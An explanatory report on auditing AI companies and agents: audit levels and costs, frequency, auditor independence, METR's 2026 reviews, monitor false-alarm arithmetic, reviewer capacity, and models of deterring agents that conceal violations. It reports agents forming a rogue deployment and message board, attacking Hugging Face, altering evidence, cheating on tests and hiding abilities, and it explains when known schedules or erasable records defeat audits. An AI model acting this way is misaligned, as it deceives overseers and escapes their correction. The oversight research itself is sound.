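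Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought that, with significant investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

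The prices are rough estimates made "with very high uncertainty". The figures for the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are especially speculative. At the time, AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, so there were no actual prices to compare them with. Automation could lower the prices, but auditors might spend the savings on more computing as the risks grow.

The first two prices are also per audit, so AAL-1 can look cheaper than it is. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major model releases are roughly 110 days apart. At that rate, an AAL-1 audit of every release would cost about $1–2 million a year, at least as much as a single AAL-2 audit.

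Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw a negative conclusion if a company refuses access without adequate justification. This is stricter than Zhao's verdict of "undecidable" for a missing record, but the two can be reconciled because a company that refuses access does so deliberately, while a missing log may be an accident.

### How often a company should audit itself

Gomez and colleagues also match the audit to the speed of change, but they focus more on the people the audit burdens. They compare four audit frequencies.

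| Frequency | Best suited to | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every year | Governance and stable infrastructure | Findings may be out of date months before the next audit |
| Every three or six months | Model behaviour and fast-changing controls, especially after a serious incident | Heavy demands on the audited teams |
| Ad hoc | An unexpected incident or change that the annual plan didn't cover | Limited assurance, and disruption for teams that may already be handling the incident |
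| Continuous | Controls that software can check, such as access permissions | Expensive software, specialist staff and a large store of sensitive data |

Quarterly audits are rare even in other high-risk industries, largely because they take so much staff time. If one audit occupies a safety team for four weeks, quarterly audits occupy it for 16 weeks a year. The same people may also be responsible for fixing what the auditors find.

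A rapid ad hoc review takes six to eight weeks, which is fast for an auditor but is between two fifths and half of the 110 days between an AI company's major releases. If each release voided the company's certificate until such a review was finished, the company would have no valid certificate for that share of the year. To avoid this gap, the auditor would have to start before the release, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want companies to give auditors notice of planned changes.

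Audits of models are the most expensive, and their findings go out of date fastest. Audits of governance are the cheapest and stay relevant longest, but they can be falsely reassuring. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, the credit-reporting company that suffered a large data breach in 2017. It had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but attackers exploited known software flaws that it hadn't fixed.

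Continuous auditing avoids most of the interruptions, but somebody has to audit the audit software. Gomez and colleagues mention the danger of an "infinite regress", in which each checking tool needs another tool to check it. This is also a practical problem. Citigroup's monitors detected nothing in May 2021 because a software bug had disabled the control they relied on.

A company can avoid needing ever more software to check its monitoring software by having people test it with synthetic attacks, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. It also has to protect the monitoring software from the agents being monitored. An October 2026 entry in METR's *Updates* recommends treating such software as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

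### Whether internal auditors are independent enough

The two proposals disagree most clearly about independence. Gomez and colleagues think an in-house team can achieve strong structural independence if its head reports directly to the board and its pay and promotion don't depend on launching models. They would also make staff wait before auditing controls they had helped to design. Brundage and colleagues think internal auditors alone are not independent enough to provide credible assurance.

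The gap is narrower on who should do the work. Gomez and colleagues think the best balance is "co-sourcing", in which an in-house head of audit brings in outside specialists for important reviews. This keeps the most sensitive information inside the company and makes the findings more believable to outsiders. But the company's own team still sets the plan and writes to the board, whereas Brundage and colleagues want an outsider to lead the audit, choose the methods and widen the scope if something suspicious turns up.

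The better proposal depends on who will rely on the audit. A board that wants to find faults early may do well with its own auditors, who know the systems and work there all year. Citigroup's internal auditors reported the weakness behind its 2022 trading accident 21 months in advance. But the public has less reason to trust a favourable internal report, because the board also benefits when the company looks safe.

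An outside auditor can still depend financially on the company it audits. In other industries, a common test is whether one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues point out that this test would be hard to apply to auditors that specialise in frontier AI, because they have so few potential clients. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. They also wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards alternative ways of paying auditors.

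### What outside reviewers did in 2026

METR, which employed three *Frontier AI Auditing* co-authors, carried out several outside reviews of AI companies in 2026. It doesn't accept payment for these reviews, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although some companies give it free use of their models.

The broadest audit was the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information, such as how they used these models internally. METR also prepared a private report for each company, according to its law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026). Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* states that no company had the right to approve the public report.

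METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, studied known incidents and collected information about the companies' monitoring. It concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not hide a large one from an active investigation by the company, or keep it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

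The second conclusion is reassuring only if the company investigates. OpenAI's staff noticed their agents' unauthorised message board in late May, the same month METR published the report, and the agents attacked Hugging Face in July. METR had also warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months, so its findings could soon be out of date. Some of METR's evidence was the companies' own statements, such as assurances that they hadn't intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible.

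METR lists 15 reports on particular models since March 2023, 12 of them produced in partnership with developers. It now thinks periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for finding misalignment than assessments of one model at its release. The Hugging Face attack supports this view, which gives less weight to releases than the schedule in *Frontier AI Auditing* does.

According to Secure AI Now, METR called for outside assessments that are "robust, independent, and sufficiently frequent". On 28 July, it also proposed event-triggered investigations, setting out the questions outsiders should answer after an incident, the access they might need and how they should share their findings. The next day, OpenAI agreed to METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

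METR's other reviews were narrower. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) tested it for 10 business days to judge how much it might speed up AI research. METR did not assess whether the model was misaligned or whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety thresholds. Anthropic could also edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

METR also reviews Anthropic's reports on its own risks. For one review, Anthropic supplied a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the sample size and framing of a staff survey. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings"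 section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

The longest of these exercises took place at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, although a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising.

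METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can check little of METR's reasoning. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It also disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

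In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. The last column below gives an estimated level for each of four later reviews, based on how their access, length and scope compare with the AAL definitions.

| Review | Access | Length | Main limit | Estimated level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Risk Report on four companies | Internal models and confidential information | Pilot in February and March | Some reliance on the companies' statements | AAL-1, with parts of AAL-2 |
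| Claude Opus 5.5 before release | Sending requests to the model | 10 business days of testing | Covered only its effect on AI research | AAL-1 |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's August report | Anthropic's internal report | "Relatively lightweight" | No other evidence | Below AAL-1 |
| Speed of AI research at Anthropic | Interviews and internal data | 11 weeks | One topic, with most of the key evidence redacted | Parts of AAL-2 |

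Most of this work is therefore at or near AAL-1. The 11-week assessment had the length and some of the access of AAL-2, but AAL-2 also covers a company's safety practices more broadly and requires the auditor to verify that the models examined are the ones in use. None of the four is close to AAL-3, which takes years and lets the auditor examine anything.

"Audit" may be too strong a word. Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-1 work wouldn't count as an audit by the standards of some other fields. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything.

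The 11-week assessment also allows a rough check on the price estimates. It took about half a person-year of METR's time. Assuming a researcher costs $500,000 a year, the labour cost about $270,000. That is slightly below the AAL-1 range, although the work went deeper than AAL-1 in some respects. But this figure excludes the free computing and the time of Anthropic's staff, and METR studied only one topic. The published prices therefore look reasonable as orders of magnitude.

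### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and desks in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the 11-week assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

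This arrangement could support a full AAL-2 audit, and a lasting presence would be a step towards AAL-3. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks. But METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and lacks bank examiners' legal powers. It also has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, which is less than the authority to examine anything it chooses.

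Donors fund METR, so it already meets the AAL-3 condition that someone other than the audited company pays. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. That would pay for many audits at the estimated prices, but METR also has to fund its research, and few people have the skills to do audits.

Anthropic is also paying to expand the supply of evaluators. It and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That averages at least $200 million a year from each firm, dozens of times the estimated price of a top-level audit, although the money is for building capacity rather than a single audit. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in their trusting the technology. Anthropic acknowledges that there is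 still no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

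## How frequency, surprise and review capacity affect what an audit catches

This example uses invented inputs. A company's payment agent takes 10,000 actions a day, every day of the year. One action in 10,000 is a breach, such as paying the same invoice twice, so the agent commits one breach a day. A staff member needs ten minutes to check an alert or an action and recognises every breach they check.

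The company's continuous self-audit uses a monitor that detects 90% of breaches and flags 0.5% of innocent actions. It raises about 51 alerts a day, of which about 1.8%, or fewer than one, are real. Checking each day's alerts takes 8.5 hours.

The event-triggered alert is a simple rule that flags any payment to a supplier whose bank details have just changed. Suppose there are five such payments a day, and they include 30% of all breaches. Checking them takes 50 minutes a day and finds a breach about every three days.

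In the scheduled review, staff read a random sample of 400 actions each quarter, and each sample has about a 4% chance of containing any breach. The external inspection happens once a year and takes 120 hours of staff time. It is certain to find any lasting fault in how the company designed or governs the agent, after six months on average.

| Audit | Staff hours a year | Single breaches found a year, out of 365 | Hours per breach found |
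| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor | 3,100 | 329 | 9 |
| Rule on changed bank details | 300 | 110 | 3 |
| Quarterly sample | 270 | 0.16, or one every six years | 1,700 |
| Yearly inspection | 120 | Looks for lasting faults instead | |

The rule takes the least review work per breach found, but it misses 255 breaches a year. The monitor misses only 36, but reading its alerts takes more than one full-time employee.

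### Changing the inputs

The monitor's workload depends far more on its false alarms than on how many breaches it catches.

| Change to the example | Alerts a day | Share that are real | Review hours a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51 | 1.8% | 8.5 |
| Monitor detects 99% of breaches | 51 | 1.9% | 8.5 |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.05% | 6 | 15% | 1 |
| Ten times as many breaches | 59 | 15% | 10 |
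| Ten times as many actions | 509 | 1.8% | 85 |
| Each alert takes 25 minutes | 51 | 1.8% | 21 |

The case in the last row could easily happen when several agents share a task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the reasoning behind a decision is then spread over several agents, so no single log contains all of it. A reviewer has to piece it together even if every log is complete and readable.

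A monitor can do well in tests even if few of its alerts in real use will be correct. The monitor in the example has a precision of 99.4% on a test in which half the cases are breaches, but only 1.8% on the payment agent. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) warns that breaches are far more common in test sets than in real use, so a good combined score on a test is weak evidence of good performance in use.

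Computer security teams have had this problem for decades. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, cites measurements from one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. At ten minutes an alert, staff would need about 1,700 hours to find each real attack, which is no better than reading the payment agent's actions at random.

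AI models can review some of the records. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) had several models review records of agent runs that people had already labelled. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best models caught nearly all attempts to cheat on a test and around 80% of cases in which an agent hid its true abilities. They conclude that AI auditors look extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but aren't yet feasible where an organisation has to catch nearly every case.

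Even the estimates work only for fairly common misbehaviour. If a monitor with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 9% of an agent's runs, the true breach rate is about 5%. But if one run in 10,000 is a breach, the monitor flags 5.0075% of runs, compared with 5% if there are no breaches. No realistic test would measure the false-alarm rate precisely enough to tell these apart.

### How much people can review

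*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the limit on human review as a simple inequality:

V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of items that need review, L is the time needed to review one properly, and C is the reviewers' available time. The payment company needs 8.5 hours a day. If its only reviewer has six, they can check 36 of the 51 alerts. Choosing those 36 at random cuts the share of breaches found from 90% to about 64%.

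The reviewer could instead spend seven minutes on each of the 51, but the reviews would probably be worse. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. Promoted examiners search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who tires. A coding agent proposes 125 actions, and a risk score determines which ones go to the simulated reviewer for approval or rejection. The rest go ahead unchecked. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%.

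| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through | If the reviewer gets everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything to a person was therefore less safe than letting the lowest-scoring actions through. The figures mean little, because Turan chose hard cases and about two thirds of the actions were dangerous. The result also follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. Turan says a study of real reviewers still has to test that assumption, but the patent evidence suggests it is reasonable.

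So it makes sense to base the monitor's threshold on how much time reviewers have. If the payment company can spare two hours a day, its staff can check 12 alerts, and the monitor can flag at most about 0.12% of actions. Some monitors can't be that selective. Suppose a monitor scores each action from 0 to 10 and gives a 10 to 0.3% of innocent actions. Even the strictest threshold then produces 30 false alarms a day. The company would have to improve the monitor, add staff or accept that nobody will check some of the highest-scoring actions.

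### Rare breaches and lasting faults

A duplicate payment happens once and doesn't affect the rest of the agent's work, so finding it requires checking nearly every action, which only software can do at a reasonable cost.

A fault that lasts until somebody fixes it gives slower audits several chances to find it. Suppose the company's policy allows the agent both to register new suppliers and to pay them, which is an obvious opening for fraud. A monitor that checks actions against this policy will pass both, however accurate it is. An inspector could find the problem in an afternoon by asking who can register a supplier.

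Sampling works well for lasting faults that affect many actions. If a bad update makes the agent apply the wrong tax rate to 1% of payments, a sample of 400 has a 98% chance of including at least one of them. If the reviewer knows the right tax rate, quarterly samples catch the fault after about seven weeks on average.

Event-triggered reviews suit faults that start with a known change. If staff test the agent whenever its supplier replaces the underlying model, they may find a new fault within hours. But these reviews can miss problems unrelated to the event that triggered them. *What Gets Measured Gets Counted* examined inspections of care homes in Ontario, three quarters of which followed critical incidents. Inspectors responding to an incident or a complaint typically didn't check food and nutrition unless it was part of the problem. Inspections after critical incidents found fewer breaches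 of the food rules, but that isn't evidence that the homes committed fewer.

### A combined plan

The payment company could use all four types and still spend much less time than it would on the original monitor alone. It would keep the rule on changed bank details and have staff check those payments before they go out. For all other actions, it would add a second stage to the monitor, which lowers the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.05% but reduces the detection rate from 90% to 80%. Anthropic's auto mode made a similar trade-off. The company would also cut the quarterly sample to 300 actions, which still has a 95% chance of including at least one instance of a fault that affects 1% of actions.

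| Part of the plan | What it is for | Staff hours a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule on changed bank details | Stopping some of the riskiest payments | 304 |
| Two-stage monitor | Other single breaches | 338 |
| Quarterly sample of 300 actions | Common faults the monitor doesn't recognise | 200 |
| Yearly outside inspection | Faults in design and governance | 120 |
| Total | | 962 |

The plan finds 86% of single breaches, compared with 90% for the original monitor, but takes less than a third of the time. It also covers lasting faults, which the monitor might never have found. The total excludes software and the outside inspector's fee.

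Whether finding 86% of breaches is good enough depends on what a breach costs. If the company went back to the one-stage monitor and kept everything else the same, it would find 93%, or about 26 more breaches a year. That would take about 2,700 extra hours, or 107 hours for each additional breach. If staff time costs $60 an hour, the extra work pays off only if catching a breach saves more than about $6,400. A company should probably accept the misses if its agent pays small office bills, but not if the agent pays for aircraft parts.

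### When the audited party knows the timetable

In these calculations, the agent breaks its rules equally often whatever the company does, although companies and people often behave better when they expect a check.

Under the US Clean Air Act, some air-quality monitors run only every sixth day, on a schedule known in advance. Using satellite data, Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found that the air was significantly worse on the other days. The difference came from short drops in pollution on the monitored days, especially when a city was at high risk of breaking the standard. Oil and Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026) reports a similar finding by the US Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general. Soot rose by about 4% when some daily monitors went offline, and by 9% at sites that collected data every third day.

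Food inspections also tend to find more problems when they are unannounced. Kosola, Kiviniemi and Lundén (2022), in *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments*, analysed 5,550 inspections of Finnish meat, fish and dairy producers. Among routine visits, inspectors gave a grade that means food safety had suffered or the producer had misled consumers in 16.2% of unannounced visits and 6.5% of announced ones. Some of this gap may reflect which producers the inspectors chose to surprise. Dairies, however, did about equally well either way.

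The gap was larger for faults that a producer could fix quickly. Serious faults in storage hygiene were about nine times as common at unannounced visits as at announced ones, and those in work clothing about eight times. Serious faults in the producers' own sampling and testing, which take longer to fix, were only about twice as common. By the same logic, surprise should matter a lot when an inspector checks whether an operator leaves its agent's safeguards switched on, and less when the inspector is looking for a design flaw that nobody could repair in a week.

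Kosola and colleagues also found that inspection intervals were only about 6% longer before visits that found serious faults than before visits that found none. The result of the previous visit predicted serious faults better. After a visit with minor faults, 16.8% of producers had serious ones the next time, compared with 5.3% after a perfect visit. An auditor with limited time could therefore return sooner to organisations that had minor faults.

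Surprise visits take longer on average to find a lasting fault, because their irregular timing leaves some long gaps. The payment company's yearly inspection takes an average of six months to find one if its date is fixed. Visits at completely random times, averaging one a year, would take 12 months. A sensible compromise is one visit on a random date within each calendar year, which takes seven months. But an organisation visited in January then knows it won't be inspected again that year, so the inspector should sometimes come twice.

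If a fault is there from the start, how long it takes to catch depends on when the first audit happens. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, by Burnat and Davidson, simulates an organisation that misreports a figure by the same amount in each of twelve rounds. A single audit found the misreport after 5.0 rounds on average, periodic audits after 2.0 and random audits after 1.3. Random audits were faster because the first one usually came earlier than the first periodic audit, so the result doesn't show that random timing is always faster. The simulation also shows that publishing the audit dates can defeat the audit. The organisation and its figures are synthetic, so the results don't measure how real companies behave.

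### Whether rare audits can deter an agent

An audit can also prevent breaches if the audited party expects to lose more from being caught than it would gain from the breach. The evidence that inspections improve compliance is encouraging but weak. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* pooled five studies and estimated that inspections cut the risk of non-compliance by 32%. Results varied widely between the studies, and the margin of error runs from a 55% cut to a 1% increase.

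Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, ask when random audits would deter an AI agent. In their mathematical model, an agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action, and decides how much effort to put into concealing the unauthorised one. The provider that trains the agent decides how often to audit and how heavily to penalise violations. The agent understands these rules.

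The starting point is a standard result from the economics of crime, in which a larger penalty allows fewer inspections. In simplified form, the share of actions the provider has to audit must exceed

g / (q × F),

where g is what the agent gains from the violation, q is the chance that an audit finds evidence despite any concealment, and F is the penalty. If the agent gains 1 point, evidence survives half the time and the penalty is 100 points, auditing just over 2% of actions is enough.

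Large penalties are hard to impose on people and companies because they can lose only what they have and can refuse to take part. The law also often caps penalties at a low level, as New York City's hiring-tool law does. But a provider that trains its own agent can make the penalty in the training objective as large as it likes.

Gans and Holden find that rare random audits can then deter every type of agent in the model if evidence of a violation survives concealment and the agent can't learn beforehand which actions the provider will audit. If an agent can erase the evidence for less than it gains from the violation, no penalty or number of audits will deter every agent. In the formula, q falls to zero and the required share of audits becomes infinite. The provider then has to protect the evidence, make concealment harder or reduce what the agent gains from a violation.

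Rare audits with severe penalties take the fewest resources, but they depend most on secrecy, because an agent gains the most under them from knowing which actions the provider will audit. If an agent can find this out with some effort, the provider has to keep auditing above a minimum rate, and raising the penalty doesn't lower that minimum.

In the model, more auditing can also make the remaining violations harder to find, because agents that still break the rules put more effort into hiding it. As a made-up example, suppose 100 agents break a rule and the auditor catches half of them. Stronger auditing deters 20, but the auditor catches only 30% of the rest. Recorded violations fall from 50 to 24, while undetected ones rise from 50 to 56. A company that looked only at its records would think violations had fallen by about half, when they had fallen by a fifth.

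### What the model implies for the July 2026 incident

Gans and Holden apply their three conditions to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. One condition held, because the evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it. The other two failed because of choices OpenAI made. The worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which could take away only their credit for the task. OpenAI had also fixed the scoring method in advance, so an agent could benefit from finding out how it worked.

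The small penalty mattered especially on tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. An agent got nothing whether it stopped or was caught cheating, so cheating could never be worse than stopping. Agents that thought they were already disqualified also had nothing more to lose by cheating.

Giving credit for stopping would change this. Suppose a successful cheat earns 1 point, an honest stop earns 0.9, and an audit finds evidence of cheating half the time. Auditing just over 20% of runs would then be enough to make stopping the better choice, even if the only penalty for cheating is losing the point. But if the provider gave 0.9 points for stopping on any task, agents might give up on hard tasks they could have solved. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) describes a separate model in which some hidden cheating on unsolvable tasks remains when only penalties are used, but a large enough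 reward for correctly reporting such tasks eliminates it.

These are predictions from theory. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, stresses that the working paper does not measure how often real agents fail or test the proposed controls in a company. Gans and Holden caution that a formal penalty may not change which action an agent prefers. A provider would have to check that training had changed the agent's behaviour.

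A simpler obstacle for most organisations is that they buy their agents and can't change the training objective. Even if the payment company could, its quarterly samples alone would deter very little. They cover 1,200 of 3.65 million actions a year, so the penalty for a breach would have to be more than 3,000 times the gain. With the rule and the monitor, which together catch 86% of breaches, a penalty of 1.2 times the gain would be enough, as long as the agent couldn't hide from them.

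The company can still change the other factors in the model. It can store the agent's records where the agent has no permission to change them, and choose each sample after the actions have happened, so the agent cannot learn in advance which ones will be reviewed. It can also limit what a violation could achieve, for example by capping the amount the agent can pay to a new account. None of these measures requires access to the agent's training, and choosing the sample later takes no extra staff time.

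### When better detection overloads the reviewers

*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) explains why buying AI that finds more violations might not solve a regulator's staffing problem. In the paper's model, a regulator commits to a detection technology and a firm decides whether to do something harmful. If the regulator catches and punishes the firm, the firm can stop, or it can pay to redesign the harmful practice so that the regulator has to detect it again.

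When penalties are limited, the model has three stable outcomes: the firm complies from the start, causes harm until the regulator recognises it, or keeps redesigning indefinitely. Better AI monitoring can move the firm from endless redesign to stopping once caught, but only if the regulator invests enough to cross a threshold. Below that threshold, the regulator may catch more violations and do more work while the total harm stays the same. If the firm also uses AI to make redesign cheaper, the threshold rises.

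This makes gradual investment look riskier than it sounds. A regulator that buys a modest tool, sees its caseload grow and finds no drop in harm might conclude that AI monitoring doesn't work, when in fact it bought too little. But the model can't be used to locate a real regulator's threshold, so a regulator that has seen no benefit can't be sure that spending more would help.

*Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, a law article, makes a similar argument. It distinguishes detecting a practice from recognising it as a new form of an old violation. Staff who treat every redesigned practice as a new case will remain behind, so an agency may gain more by learning new patterns quickly than by scanning more data.

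Jin and colleagues add that false alarms matter as much as detection when people have to review each AI alert and have no spare time. Suppose a regulator's staff can review 200 company filings a month. Its old software flags 200, of which 20 contain real violations, and the staff find all 20. The regulator then buys software that flags 1,000 filings, of which 60 contain real violations. The new software detects three times as many violations, but if the staff review 200 of the flagged filings at random, they will find about 12. If the software ranked the filings well enough to put half of the real violations in the top 200, the staff would find 30.
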